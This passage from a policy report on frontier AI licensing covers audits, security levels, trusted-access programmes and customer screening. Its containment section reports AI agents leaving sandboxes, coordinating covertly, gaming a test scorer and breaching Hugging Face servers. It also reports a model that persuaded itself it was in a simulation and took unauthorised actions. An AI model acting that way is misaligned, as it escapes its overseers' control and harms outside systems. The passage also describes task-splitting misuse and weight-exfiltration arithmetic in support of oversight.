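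The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as it stood before final passage, lets the auditor see all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read the materials on its premises. The auditor's report must describe any material departures from the law's requirements, assess the developer's internal controls and explain the audit methods. The bill does not say how long an audit should last or whether the auditor must test a model itself. An auditor might therefore comply either by spending months repeating the developer's experiments or by mostly reading documents.

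The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days and send it to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. A critical report does not stop a release. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation, such as a failure to follow the framework, and up to $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). For a company that only just qualifies, these maximums are 0.2% and 0.6% of annual revenue. Publicity may have more effect than the fines, because customers and insurers will be able to read that a developer broke its own rules.

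A separate part of the Act requires registration, which is closer to licensing. From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid a fee. The statement lists only details such as owners, addresses and contacts, and the state does not assess the company's models before accepting it. Failing to register carries a penalty of $1,000 a day.

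Bills such as the FRONTIER Act would require audits at the federal level, but so far the companies have only made promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI). Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and deployment, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. Under the accord, an outside auditor or evaluator will make its own assessment, and an independent committee of the board will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. Infosecurity Magazine notes that the accord creates no regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

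The accord names no common auditor or single testing method, according to Kumari in *US AI accord*. CNA reported that the White House met the companies on 3 December and announced a timetable. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put the controls in place. The minimum internal standards for those controls are due on 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have their board committees meet by the same day. An auditor hired on time could therefore start work before the company has settled the standards the auditor is to check.

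The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, likes the flexibility of this arrangement but asks who will decide whether a company's controls are "robust" and whether a good audit would protect the company from legal action. It sees one possible means of enforcement, which is that the Federal Trade Commission might act against a company that broke a public promise. This would not cover a new developer that never signed, because it would have made no such promise.

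### Drugs and aircraft

People who want AI systems approved before release often point to drug approval, as Gary Marcus did before the Senate in 2023. Since 1962, American law has required a drug maker to show, through adequate and well-controlled studies, that its product works for a stated use. In a typical late-stage trial, researchers randomly assign patients to the drug or to a comparison treatment. The two groups should otherwise be alike, so if one does better by more than chance would explain, the drug is the likely cause.

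The trial result supports a claim about a specific dose, illness and kind of patient. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves the drug for that use. Doctors may prescribe it for other uses, but the trial provides little evidence of how well it will work in those cases. Trials also miss rare or delayed harms. If none of 3,000 patients suffers a particular side effect, it could still affect one patient in a thousand, according to the formula used above for AI tests. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and its maker withdrew it in 2004 after a longer trial found more heart attacks and strokes among people who took it. Drug regulation therefore depends on monitoring after approval as well as trials before it.

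In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell say they think that simply copying what they call "approval regulation" would suit frontier AI badly. Under approval regulation, a company must run a minimum set of experiments, and the government grants or refuses a licence based on the results. A drug is a fixed substance, but it is hard to say where one AI model ends and another begins, or whether the product includes the tools connected to it. Drug regulators usually know what kinds of harm to look for, while nobody can reliably estimate the probability of some of the harms people fear from AI. These harms can also spread beyond the person using the product, and many companies may be involved in building and deploying a single product.

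Carpenter and Ezell leave open whether approval could work, but suggest that governments first learn from lighter forms of regulation and improve the tests. An authority could also approve a model for a stated use, such as reading medical scans in hospitals with a particular set of safeguards. A hospital would learn more from this than from a general statement that the model is safe. It would not address the risk that someone uses the same model to plan an attack.

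Aircraft are closer to AI models in complexity. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve an aircraft's design before an airline can fly it commercially, but it has long let qualified employees of the manufacturer do much of the certification work on its behalf. The FAA could not easily employ enough specialists to do all the work itself, and commercial flying became extremely safe under this system.

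The Boeing 737 MAX showed how delegated certification can fail. Boeing added software called MCAS that could automatically push the aircraft's nose down based on readings from a single sensor. During development, Boeing gave MCAS much more power over the aircraft, but important parts of the FAA did not learn of the change. According to the final report of the House transportation committee (2020), a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and described the result as catastrophic. Boeing employees authorised to represent the FAA knew about this and did not tell the agency. The FAA approved the aircraft in 2017. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on flights in October 2018 and March 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

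In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA officials responsible for training requirements, and it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge. By then Congress had ordered manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information and given the FAA more control over which of their employees could act on the agency's behalf. The FAA had always had full legal power to refuse approval, but it lacked the information to use that power because the people checking the design worked for the company that wanted to sell it. Developers also do much of the testing of frontier models themselves, so a licensing authority would need a way to discover a late change that staff had not reported.

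### Who picks, pays and approves the auditor

An outside auditor faces less pressure than an employee, but it still wants to keep its clients. Under the Illinois law, the developer chooses the auditor and pays it. Neither may hold a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the audit's result. But the developer will need another audit the following year and can hire a more lenient auditor.

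An experiment in Gujarat, India, shows how much the way auditors are chosen, paid and checked can affect their reports. Factories there had to hire auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, worked with the state's regulator to change this arrangement for a random group of factories. The regulator assigned their auditors at random, paid the auditors from a central fund and had some of their measurements repeated. These auditors were 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories then cut their pollution. An AI audit involves more judgement than a pollution reading, so a lenient verdict is harder for anyone else to detect.

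Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties and observe waiting periods before moving to or from a developer. They also call for standard contract terms, so that companies cannot shop around for a favourable auditor, and for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors. None of the American schemes assigns auditors at random or pays them from a common fund. A common fund would be simple to run for an industry with a handful of leading companies. Random assignment would be harder, because few organisations have the necessary skills and many of them already work for the developers.

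Somebody also has to judge whether the auditors are competent. National accreditation bodies assess the certifiers for management standards such as ISO/IEC 42001, and the US Defense Department uses a similar system to check its contractors' computer security. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" for AI, modelled on the board that has overseen the accountants of American public companies since the Enron scandal. The non-profit could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have final approval of its standards.

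California has started to build a similar system, with two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors that it recognises as expert in assessing AI risk. The agency must also set procedures for suspending them, for example over conflicts of interest or lapses in cybersecurity. The auditors may charge the companies they assess market rates. The second law, *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026), is stricter for auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a covered AI audit without joining a public register, and the agency can remove auditors for misconduct. Auditors may not seek or accept a job with a client while they are taking part in its audit. An earlier draft would also have barred them from taking one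 for 12 months afterwards.

Supervising auditors costs the state money even when it does none of the auditing itself. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) recorded that the agency expected the 2025 draft of the bill to cost $5 million to $10 million a year.

Illinois requires audits but has no scheme for approving auditors, while California's SB 813 provides for approved auditors but states that no company needs one to develop or operate an AI system. Under an early version of the bill, courts would have presumed that the maker of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless an injured person proved otherwise (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). This would have given developers a strong reason to volunteer for certification, but also to seek a lenient certifier. The legislature dropped the presumption, and under the final law a court may consider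 an audit but need not treat it as conclusive.

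## Security duties of those who hold the models

An audit or a licence covers only the copies of a model that the developer controls. No authority can attach conditions to a stolen copy or order its withdrawal, so rules about who may use a model work only while the weights stay secure.

Running a stolen model costs very little compared with building one. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cites a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4 and an estimated running cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens. By then, at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had leaked irreversibly.

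The size of model weights makes them easier to defend. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* points out that nobody can memorise terabytes of numbers or pass them on in conversation, and that moving so much data in secret is hard. Training methods are harder to protect. According to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), they are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and a short conversation can give some of them away. A rival who learns the methods must still pay for a training run, but security rules that cover only weights would not stop the methods from leaking.

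### The five security levels

For its 2024 report, RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal model weights, including software flaws, bribery and armed break-ins. It then defined five security levels by the kind of attacker each should stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, access logs, commercial security software |
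| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Encrypted weights kept only on servers; guarded data centres; outside penetration tests |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Few central copies; interfaces that hinder copying; two people to approve sensitive changes |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Physically separate storage; hardware limits on outgoing data; encryption during use |
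| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone; very few trusted suppliers |

Strong security in one area does not make up for a gap in another. For example, excellent software will not protect a developer whose technician accepts a bribe.

The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but not on the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder a leading state. RAND offers its lists as guidance and says they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A licence that required "SL4" without listing specific measures would therefore leave the assessor to decide what to check.

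### Moving from SL3 to SL4

Suppose a developer at SL3 keeps its model's weights in a few central places, on machines that do no other work. To reach SL4, it would have to move the weights into physically separate setups with a small number of defined connections to the outside. A cloud provider could host such a setup only if it gave the developer's machines at least their own room. Staff would remove cameras, speakers and wireless parts from the machines and block unused ports.

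The developer would also have to limit in hardware how much data can leave. If a setup can send out R bytes a year and a thief wants S bytes, the theft takes

t = S / R.

Copying two terabytes of weights over an ordinary ten-gigabit connection would take about 27 minutes. RAND suggests limiting outbound data each year to perhaps 5% of the size of the weights, or 100 gigabytes here, so that the theft would take 20 years. But a thief may settle for a compressed copy. At four bits per parameter, the model shrinks to 500 gigabytes, which would take five years to steal. RAND advises developers to assume that the useful size is at least ten times smaller than the actual size, in which case the theft would take two years at most. The developer would have to cut the annual limit to ten gigabytes to make it take 20 years again.

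Such a limit is hard to combine with a public service. At about four bytes per token, 100 gigabytes a year allows 68 million tokens a day, or about 137,000 answers of 500 tokens each. A popular chatbot sends out far more, although compressing the text would help. The developer could give each server its own allowance, but a thief who got into 20 servers could take a full copy within a year. RAND's experts argued heatedly over these limits, which some found extremely useful and compatible with normal work and others thought ineffective and very disruptive.

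Staff access becomes slower and more closely watched. For SL3, RAND gives the example of letting at most 100 people run their own code on the weights with limited output, 50 work with them directly on an isolated network, and 20 make copies. At SL4, entering the storage area alone or in a pair would require further approval, and nobody could bring in a phone or laptop. Changes to the code that controls access to the weights would wait at least 24 hours to give other employees time to spot malicious changes. People with direct access would go through a programme like the one the US military uses for those who handle nuclear weapons.

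SL3 relies on software interfaces that the security team has reviewed. For SL4, the developer would replace them at the boundary with simple, special-purpose hardware that accepts only requests to run or train the model. Inside the boundary, it would use confidential computing, in which a chip decrypts the weights only within a protected area that runs approved code. RAND also wanted this area to withstand physical attack, but the AI chips available in 2024 did not offer that. The developer would also need to audit the code in its hardware, and RAND identified network cards and AI chips as large gaps.

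RAND recommends a security team of about 100 people for SL4, compared with at least two dozen people or 5% of all staff, whichever is more, for SL3. If each member costs $500,000 a year, the SL4 team alone would cost $50 million a year. Researchers would also lose time, because popular machine-learning software depends on so much outside code that it would probably fail the security review. RAND's experts disagreed most about measures that slow down research and collaboration.

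### What SL5 still lacks

In 2024, RAND wrote that nobody could yet reach SL5 and that developers would probably need help from national security agencies. Sella Nevo, who co-wrote that report, has since proposed a national programme to reach it (Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*). A non-profit group, the SL5 Task Force (2026), published the first version of a standard in March and updated it in June. The group wants developers to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, and is aiming for 2028 or 2029. Developers would have to prepare for years beforehand, because the standard affects how they construct buildings and order hardware. More than 50 people are taking part, including decision-makers at AI companies, chip makers and national security officials, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

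RAND has become more optimistic about SL5 security, but only for sites that run finished models. Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that a developer could build such a site today with proven technology. The site would have fixed software, few connections and little physical access, so RAND recommends it for national security and emergency response. The report also calls for detailed designs and prototypes, which suggests that the individual technologies are better proven than the complete site.

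Training a model at SL5 is harder. *Open Questions*, part of the Task Force's standard, warns that developers may have to carry large amounts of data between sites on physical media if they cannot secure the network links. That could rule out training one model across distant data centres. *Open Questions* also leaves open whether suitable AI chips will arrive in time. The standard's *Security Architecture* notes that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a separate processor for part of their protection, and that commercial chip makers do not plan for attackers with physical access to the hardware. An attacker might also combine several permitted operations to extract data that none of them would reveal alone.

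Assessors will need more precise standards for the lower levels too. In July 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued a draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026). *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's alert, describes it as an analysis of threats and gaps with basic recommendations. The agenda NIST (2026) published for a workshop that month lists talks on a RAND standard for SL3 and on the Task Force's work.

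### What binds developers and what they promise

The EU AI Act requires "adequate" cybersecurity for the models it presumes to be most capable and for the physical infrastructure they run on. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 offers developers a voluntary way to show compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Signatories must state which attackers their security is meant to stop, and these must include insiders and non-state outsiders. This corresponds roughly to SL3. The Code lists measures such as encrypting unreleased weights, restricting access to them and checking the backgrounds of staff, but signatories may use others that achieve the same goal. It exempts models less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download, since stealing them would add little danger.

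California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish how they protect unreleased model weights and to follow what they publish, but it lets them decide how strong that protection should be. The law also requires them to report critical safety incidents, but a theft of weights, even by a foreign government, counts as one only if it results in death or injury. The Illinois audits, which begin in 2028, will also cover security.

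Company policies are more specific about attackers, but the companies can rewrite them. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it had introduced protections against most non-state attackers, including early limits on outgoing data. Those protections did not cover state hackers who targeted the company specifically. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* now lists preventing the theft, sabotage or manipulation of the company's models as a goal. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework recommended SL4 on RAND's scale for models that could fully automate AI research.

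Outsiders can seldom tell whether a company has met such a goal. In *Security*, a talk from May 2025, the speaker had to estimate the developers' security herself because the information was not public. Signatories of the EU Code describe their measures to the Commission's AI Office, and the public sees a summary at most. Anthropic's published account of how it meets its voluntary commitments is self-reported. Full disclosure would help attackers, so an independent assessor would have to see the details in confidence and publish only a verdict.

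### Keeping a model inside its test environment

Cyber rules for power grids and nuclear plants are mainly about keeping intruders out. A developer of frontier models must also prevent the model from breaking out of its authorized environment. Limits designed to stop weight theft do little to prevent this. RAND gives 400 kilobytes an hour as an example of an output limit at SL3. At that rate, copying out a two-terabyte model would take more than 500 years, but sending out a stolen password or a malicious command would take moments.

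In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their ability to exploit software flaws. The models ran as agents, able to carry out long series of actions with software tools. Each was supposed to work in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never intended to release. A licence that covered only released models would not have applied to it.

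During training in May, agents began using an internal service that supplied software to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team noticed both around 26 May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a cyber test, but the staff on call advised that nobody needed to stop it. The agents overloaded the service in early July. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July, but the agents found another way out the next day. By 13 July they had run commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face made the breach public.

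The test rewarded persistence, even on tasks that may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks agents discussed on their message board during the incident came from this group. Greenblatt (2026), who investigated the incident for Redwood Research and METR, two AI research organisations, reports that about 1,200 agents used the board between 7 and 13 July. The agents found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours, then spent days trying to get the cheat past a scorer. Many already had the answer that OpenAI's scorer required, so the extra work, including much of the attack on Hugging Face, did not raise their scores. Some agents recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to join.

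OpenAI had switched off safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. In experiments after the incident, it found that adding the instructions and software of its public products could make models more than a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure. OpenAI also had systems that searched models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it was not running them on these tests. It judges in hindsight that the current version of those systems would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. An alert might not have been enough, since the staff on call in June had received one and let the test continue.

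Anthropic's failures had a different immediate cause. On 30 July it reported three cases in which Claude models had entered real computer systems because someone had misconfigured an outside company's test environment and left it connected to the internet. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported another case from its own testing. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model then took actions they had not authorised.

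The earliest of the three cases occurred in April and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own failure. In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar found no sign that the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. According to Anthropic's account, quoted in the letter, Mythos 5 correctly recognised that publishing a software package would be an attack if the environment were real, but persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. Developers therefore cannot rely on a model to behave well in the real world if it may mistake the real world for a test. Anthropic has acknowledged that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misconduct this severe.

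### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

OpenAI delayed training runs and locked away the weights of the research model. For the riskiest work, it now requires sandboxes with two separate layers of network isolation, so that a single flaw should no longer allow access to the internet. It monitors the reasoning of its stronger models whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning (training by reward) or in tests. OpenAI expects staff to pause the work if they receive one of the most severe alerts and cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false. The company is also training models to stop when a task is impossible, and is clarifying who may halt a run and who may restart it. Some of these measures, including a tool for shutting down tests across the company, were still in development when OpenAI described them in August.

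Anthropic moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security and introduced new rules for outside testers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* (2026) also lists real-time monitoring, stronger sandboxes and stricter controls on training among the company's measures. The company also tests models before release on a deliberately misconfigured task that has no permitted solution, to see whether they leave the environment to look for one.

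These are the companies' own choices, and a licence could make some of them conditions. The most useful condition might be a duty to report escapes that harm nobody. OpenAI had weeks of warning before the attack, and Hugging Face could have prepared if it had known. California's definition of a critical incident includes a loss of control over a model, but again only if it causes death or injury. A separate clause covers models that deceive their developers in ways that materially increase catastrophic risk, but it is doubtful that the early warnings at OpenAI would have met that test.

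### Security and outside evaluation

Strict security makes it harder for outsiders to check a developer's claims. At SL4, RAND recommends never giving third parties access to the weights or the area that holds them. But deeper audits require access to a model's internals, and each tester with that access is another possible route for a thief. Anthropic's three incidents also show that a tester's mistake can let a model out.

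The developer's terms can also limit what an investigation finds. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. They state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. But OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excluded the missed warnings of May and June, which OpenAI disclosed in its own report and which are the focus of Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). METR has since called for independent investigations of root causes, which could take weeks or months and would need deep access, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent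 root cause investigations*.

The conflict is smaller if outsiders can study a model without taking a copy. RAND's measures for SL3 already let researchers run their own code on the weights in a setup that limits output, or work with them on an isolated network in a room without other devices. Auditors could use the same arrangements after a background check. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that working closely with American and British government testers materially improved its security. But on-site testing lets the developer see what the testers are looking for, and a small non-profit group may not be able to afford months at a developer's premises. A licensing authority could pay for the secure room and require the developer to let testers choose which events and records they examine.

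## Deciding who may use a model

A developer that keeps a model's weights to itself can choose who uses the model and which of its abilities each customer gets. During 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began offering their models' strongest hacking abilities to vetted security workers but not to anyone else. This arrangement, called trusted access, resembles a licence for users, except that the company writes the criteria and judges the applicants. Cybersecurity came first because a model that can find software flaws for defenders to repair can also find them for attackers to exploit.

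### From application to withdrawal

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* asks applicants to prove who they are and explain what they want to do. The person applying shows a passport or other government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number.

An identity check cannot show what someone intends, so applicants for access to a model's more dangerous abilities need outside evidence of the work they do. A firm that does penetration testing, which means breaking into a client's systems with permission, can show an accreditation or a recent credit for finding a software flaw. A smaller firm without either needs to have been in business for a year, employ two certified testers and provide a recent contract, test report or client reference.

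Anthropic then grants a tier, which loosens the model's safeguards for some kinds of work. Anthropic still forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks and physical damage in every tier. On most business accounts, an administrator must also turn on access for particular staff. OpenAI similarly ties each approval to a particular project, model, and person or service.

Monitoring continues after approval. Anthropic keeps customers' data by default, and its staff can review what automated systems flag. It may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees a breach of its policies. OpenAI can also withdraw an individual's access over poor account security, for example if the user no longer has a hardware key, a small physical device needed to sign in. To regain access, the user must pass the identity check again and reapply, and may be refused.

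### Glasswing, Daybreak and the biology programme

In April 2026, Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview to partners it had chosen for Project Glasswing. They included companies such as Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that Anthropic said build or maintain critical software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities by 22 May, and checking and repairing them had become harder than finding them.

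In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries. The company estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) put the total at about 200 and reported that Anthropic declined to name the new members. But Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers to need the most advanced cyber tools, at least a thousand times as many as Glasswing had admitted.

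A hand-picked list could not grow that far. Security workers apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which the company expanded in October from one level of access to three. Glasswing's members move to the highest level.

OpenAI relied on applications from the start. It launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February with automated identity checks and later added more tiers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. In August it reorganised the scheme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. OpenAI says "thousands" of security professionals take part, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. Anthropic's description of its own programme gives no total.

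| Tier | Who may apply | What it unlocks | Data kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Malware analysis, incident response, checking of vulnerabilities | Retention required, with some exemptions |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users each | Penetration testing and exploit development | As above |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users each, reviewed with the US government | Testing of critical systems such as power grids | As above |
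| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Adults, businesses and governments | Fewer refusals for defensive work on some models | Approval does not include zero retention |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Businesses and other organisations | Advanced security testing and specialised cyber models | As above |
| Anthropic, Life Sciences Verification Program | Life sciences researchers | Advanced biology abilities | 30 days by default for Mythos models |

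The difference between tiers can be large. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models completed requests for advanced hacking, such as combining several software flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its usual safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Red access, completed 95%. Blue access removed the filters around the model, but the model itself had also been trained to refuse. Most of the tested work is outside what Blue is meant to allow, so the test does not measure how useful Blue is for ordinary defence.

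Biology has followed a similar path on a smaller scale. IntuitionLabs (2026) described the Life Sciences Verification Program as invite-only in September. By late November, researchers could apply, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Mythos 5.2 and the public Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Admission therefore gives researchers access to abilities that the public model has but its safeguards block.

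### Know-your-customer rules for cloud providers

Many customers use a model through a cloud provider, which rents out computers and often sells access to other companies' models. The US government once planned to make cloud providers verify their customers' identity, as banks must under know-your-customer rules.

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring American providers and their foreign resellers to collect customers' names, addresses, payment details and internet addresses. They would also have had to verify foreign customers' identities, certify their own procedures to the department every year, and report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

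The Biden administration left office without issuing a final rule. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order that was the basis for the reports on AI training, but he left in place his own 2021 order, which was the basis for the identity checks. American providers must still obey sanctions law. In May 2025, the Commerce Department also told them to watch for customers renting advanced chips to train models for weapons or military intelligence in countries such as China. Neither duty requires a provider to verify every foreign customer.

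Developers have filled part of the gap by contract. A company that uses Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft must link its cloud account to Anthropic's verification portal and prove that it controls the account. On one Google service, it must also agree to share data with Anthropic. These checks cover people who want the restricted abilities of a particular developer's models, but not people who rent computers to run an open-weight model. The 2024 proposal would have required providers to identify those renters if they were foreign.

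### What screening can achieve

In OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access*, the company concedes that it does not expect its checks to prevent all misuse. An illustrative calculation shows why even a good screening process makes many mistakes. Suppose 1,000,000 people apply to use a model and 100 of them are malicious. The process detects 95% of the malicious applicants and wrongly refuses 2% of the legitimate ones:

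malicious applicants admitted = 100 × 0.05 = 5

legitimate applicants refused = 999,900 × 0.02 = 19,998

The developer turns away about 210 legitimate people for every malicious one it stops, so a person it refuses has less than a 0.5% chance of being malicious. The process is fairly accurate, but legitimate applicants outnumber malicious ones by about ten thousand to one, so a small error rate among them produces most of the refusals. Whether five malicious users are too many depends on what each can do with the model.

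Letting refused applicants try again helps both legitimate and malicious people. If everyone who is refused tries once more and the two results are independent, only about 400 legitimate people fail twice. But Anthropic lets applicants try again after seven days, and a malicious person with a 5% chance each time would have a 51% chance of getting in within 14 attempts, or about three months. In practice the attempts are not independent, because the developer can recognise someone who returns under the same name, but an attacker with a supply of false identities would have a chance closer to 51%.

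The developer can make far fewer mistakes by opening the model to everyone and screening only those who want its hacking abilities. If 5% of the legitimate users want them, 49,995 apply, and the process wrongly refuses about 1,000. Those people can still use the model for everything else. If all 100 malicious people apply, five still get the hacking abilities. But the other 95 now have the ordinary model and can try to defeat its safeguards.

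Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in June 2026. Its filters passed some risky requests about cybersecurity and biology to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, as Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) explains. LeoDex's *Anthropic launches Claude Mythos 5 for cybersecurity, Fable 5 for public* reported that the filters did this in fewer than 5% of sessions. The low rate is good for ordinary users, but it does not measure how many harmful requests the filters missed.

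### Stolen accounts and intermediaries

The calculation assumes that an account stays with the person who passed the check. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities, partly through services that resell access. These ordinary accounts are easier to obtain than verified ones, but a well-funded attacker would have a stronger reason to pursue verified accounts.

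Developers have concentrated on guarding against stolen credentials. Individuals in OpenAI's programme must pass a government ID check and sign in with a hardware key, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. A thief with only the password cannot use the account. OpenAI does not accept a digital key stored on a phone or in a password manager, because software can copy it. Anthropic requires organisations to replace, at least every seven days, the keys that let programs use the model. From 15 December 2026 it will stop accepting such keys for Defense Access.

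None of this stops a verified user from willingly doing work for someone else. Anthropic's caps of 75 and 25 users limit the damage. If an organisation exceeds its cap, all its workspaces lose access until it complies. Verification can also fail. OpenAI found a technical fault in its process, removed access from the affected Blue accounts and asked their owners to apply again.

A ban on all intermediaries would exclude businesses too small to employ security staff. OpenAI forbids ordinary Daybreak members to resell access or build it into products for customers, but OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* allows approved partners to do so. Anthropic approves services in which a security firm's staff run the model and give the client only the finished work. It also accepts some defensive products if customers cannot direct the model or see its raw output. It does not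 yet accept products that let customers write their own prompts. These conditions let a small business benefit from the model without gaining a tool it could misuse, although the developer must trust the security firm to know its clients.

### Harmful tasks in innocent pieces

A user who passes every check can still hide an attack by splitting it into requests that look harmless. Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude in late 2025 to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets. The group told the model it was working for a cybersecurity firm and gave it small tasks without the context that would have revealed their purpose.

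A filter that examines one request at a time is poorly suited to catching misuse spread across several conversations. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave an example in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Someone might ask about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access, or what security tools can detect, in another. The developer needs some record of both conversations to connect them.

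Anthropic therefore keeps prompts and answers from its Mythos models for 30 days by default. It admitted in a risk report that customers would dislike this and that it might lose business to competitors with looser rules. Many companies handle medical, financial or other confidential material and have promised their own customers not to let outsiders store it.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system called Private Safety Processing, which the company says lets it monitor customers with zero data retention without reading their data. The customer's prompts and answers stay on computers the customer controls, or on OpenAI's computers under encryption keys the customer holds. Automated software looks for suspicious patterns across the prompts and answers and sends OpenAI only the type and severity of the problem. Staff cannot see the conversation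 even after an alert, but a customer who thinks the alert is wrong can choose to share the relevant material.

This system protects privacy better than a 30-day log, but it leaves OpenAI less able to tell an attack from an authorised test. By November OpenAI required the system for anyone using GPT-6 Cyber without data retention. Anthropic plans a similar option. The 30-day log was meant to prevent unrecorded use of the cyber programme, but until the new option is ready, some customers with an existing exemption can use the programme without the log.

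Neither method helps if the attacker divides the work between models from different developers. Someone could ask Claude about a network, ask an OpenAI model about detection tools and write the malicious code with an open-weight model on a private computer. Each company would see only the requests sent to it. Developers could share warnings about suspicious customers, but this would also reduce the privacy of people who never agreed to the rules of the company receiving the warning.

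### Who is left out

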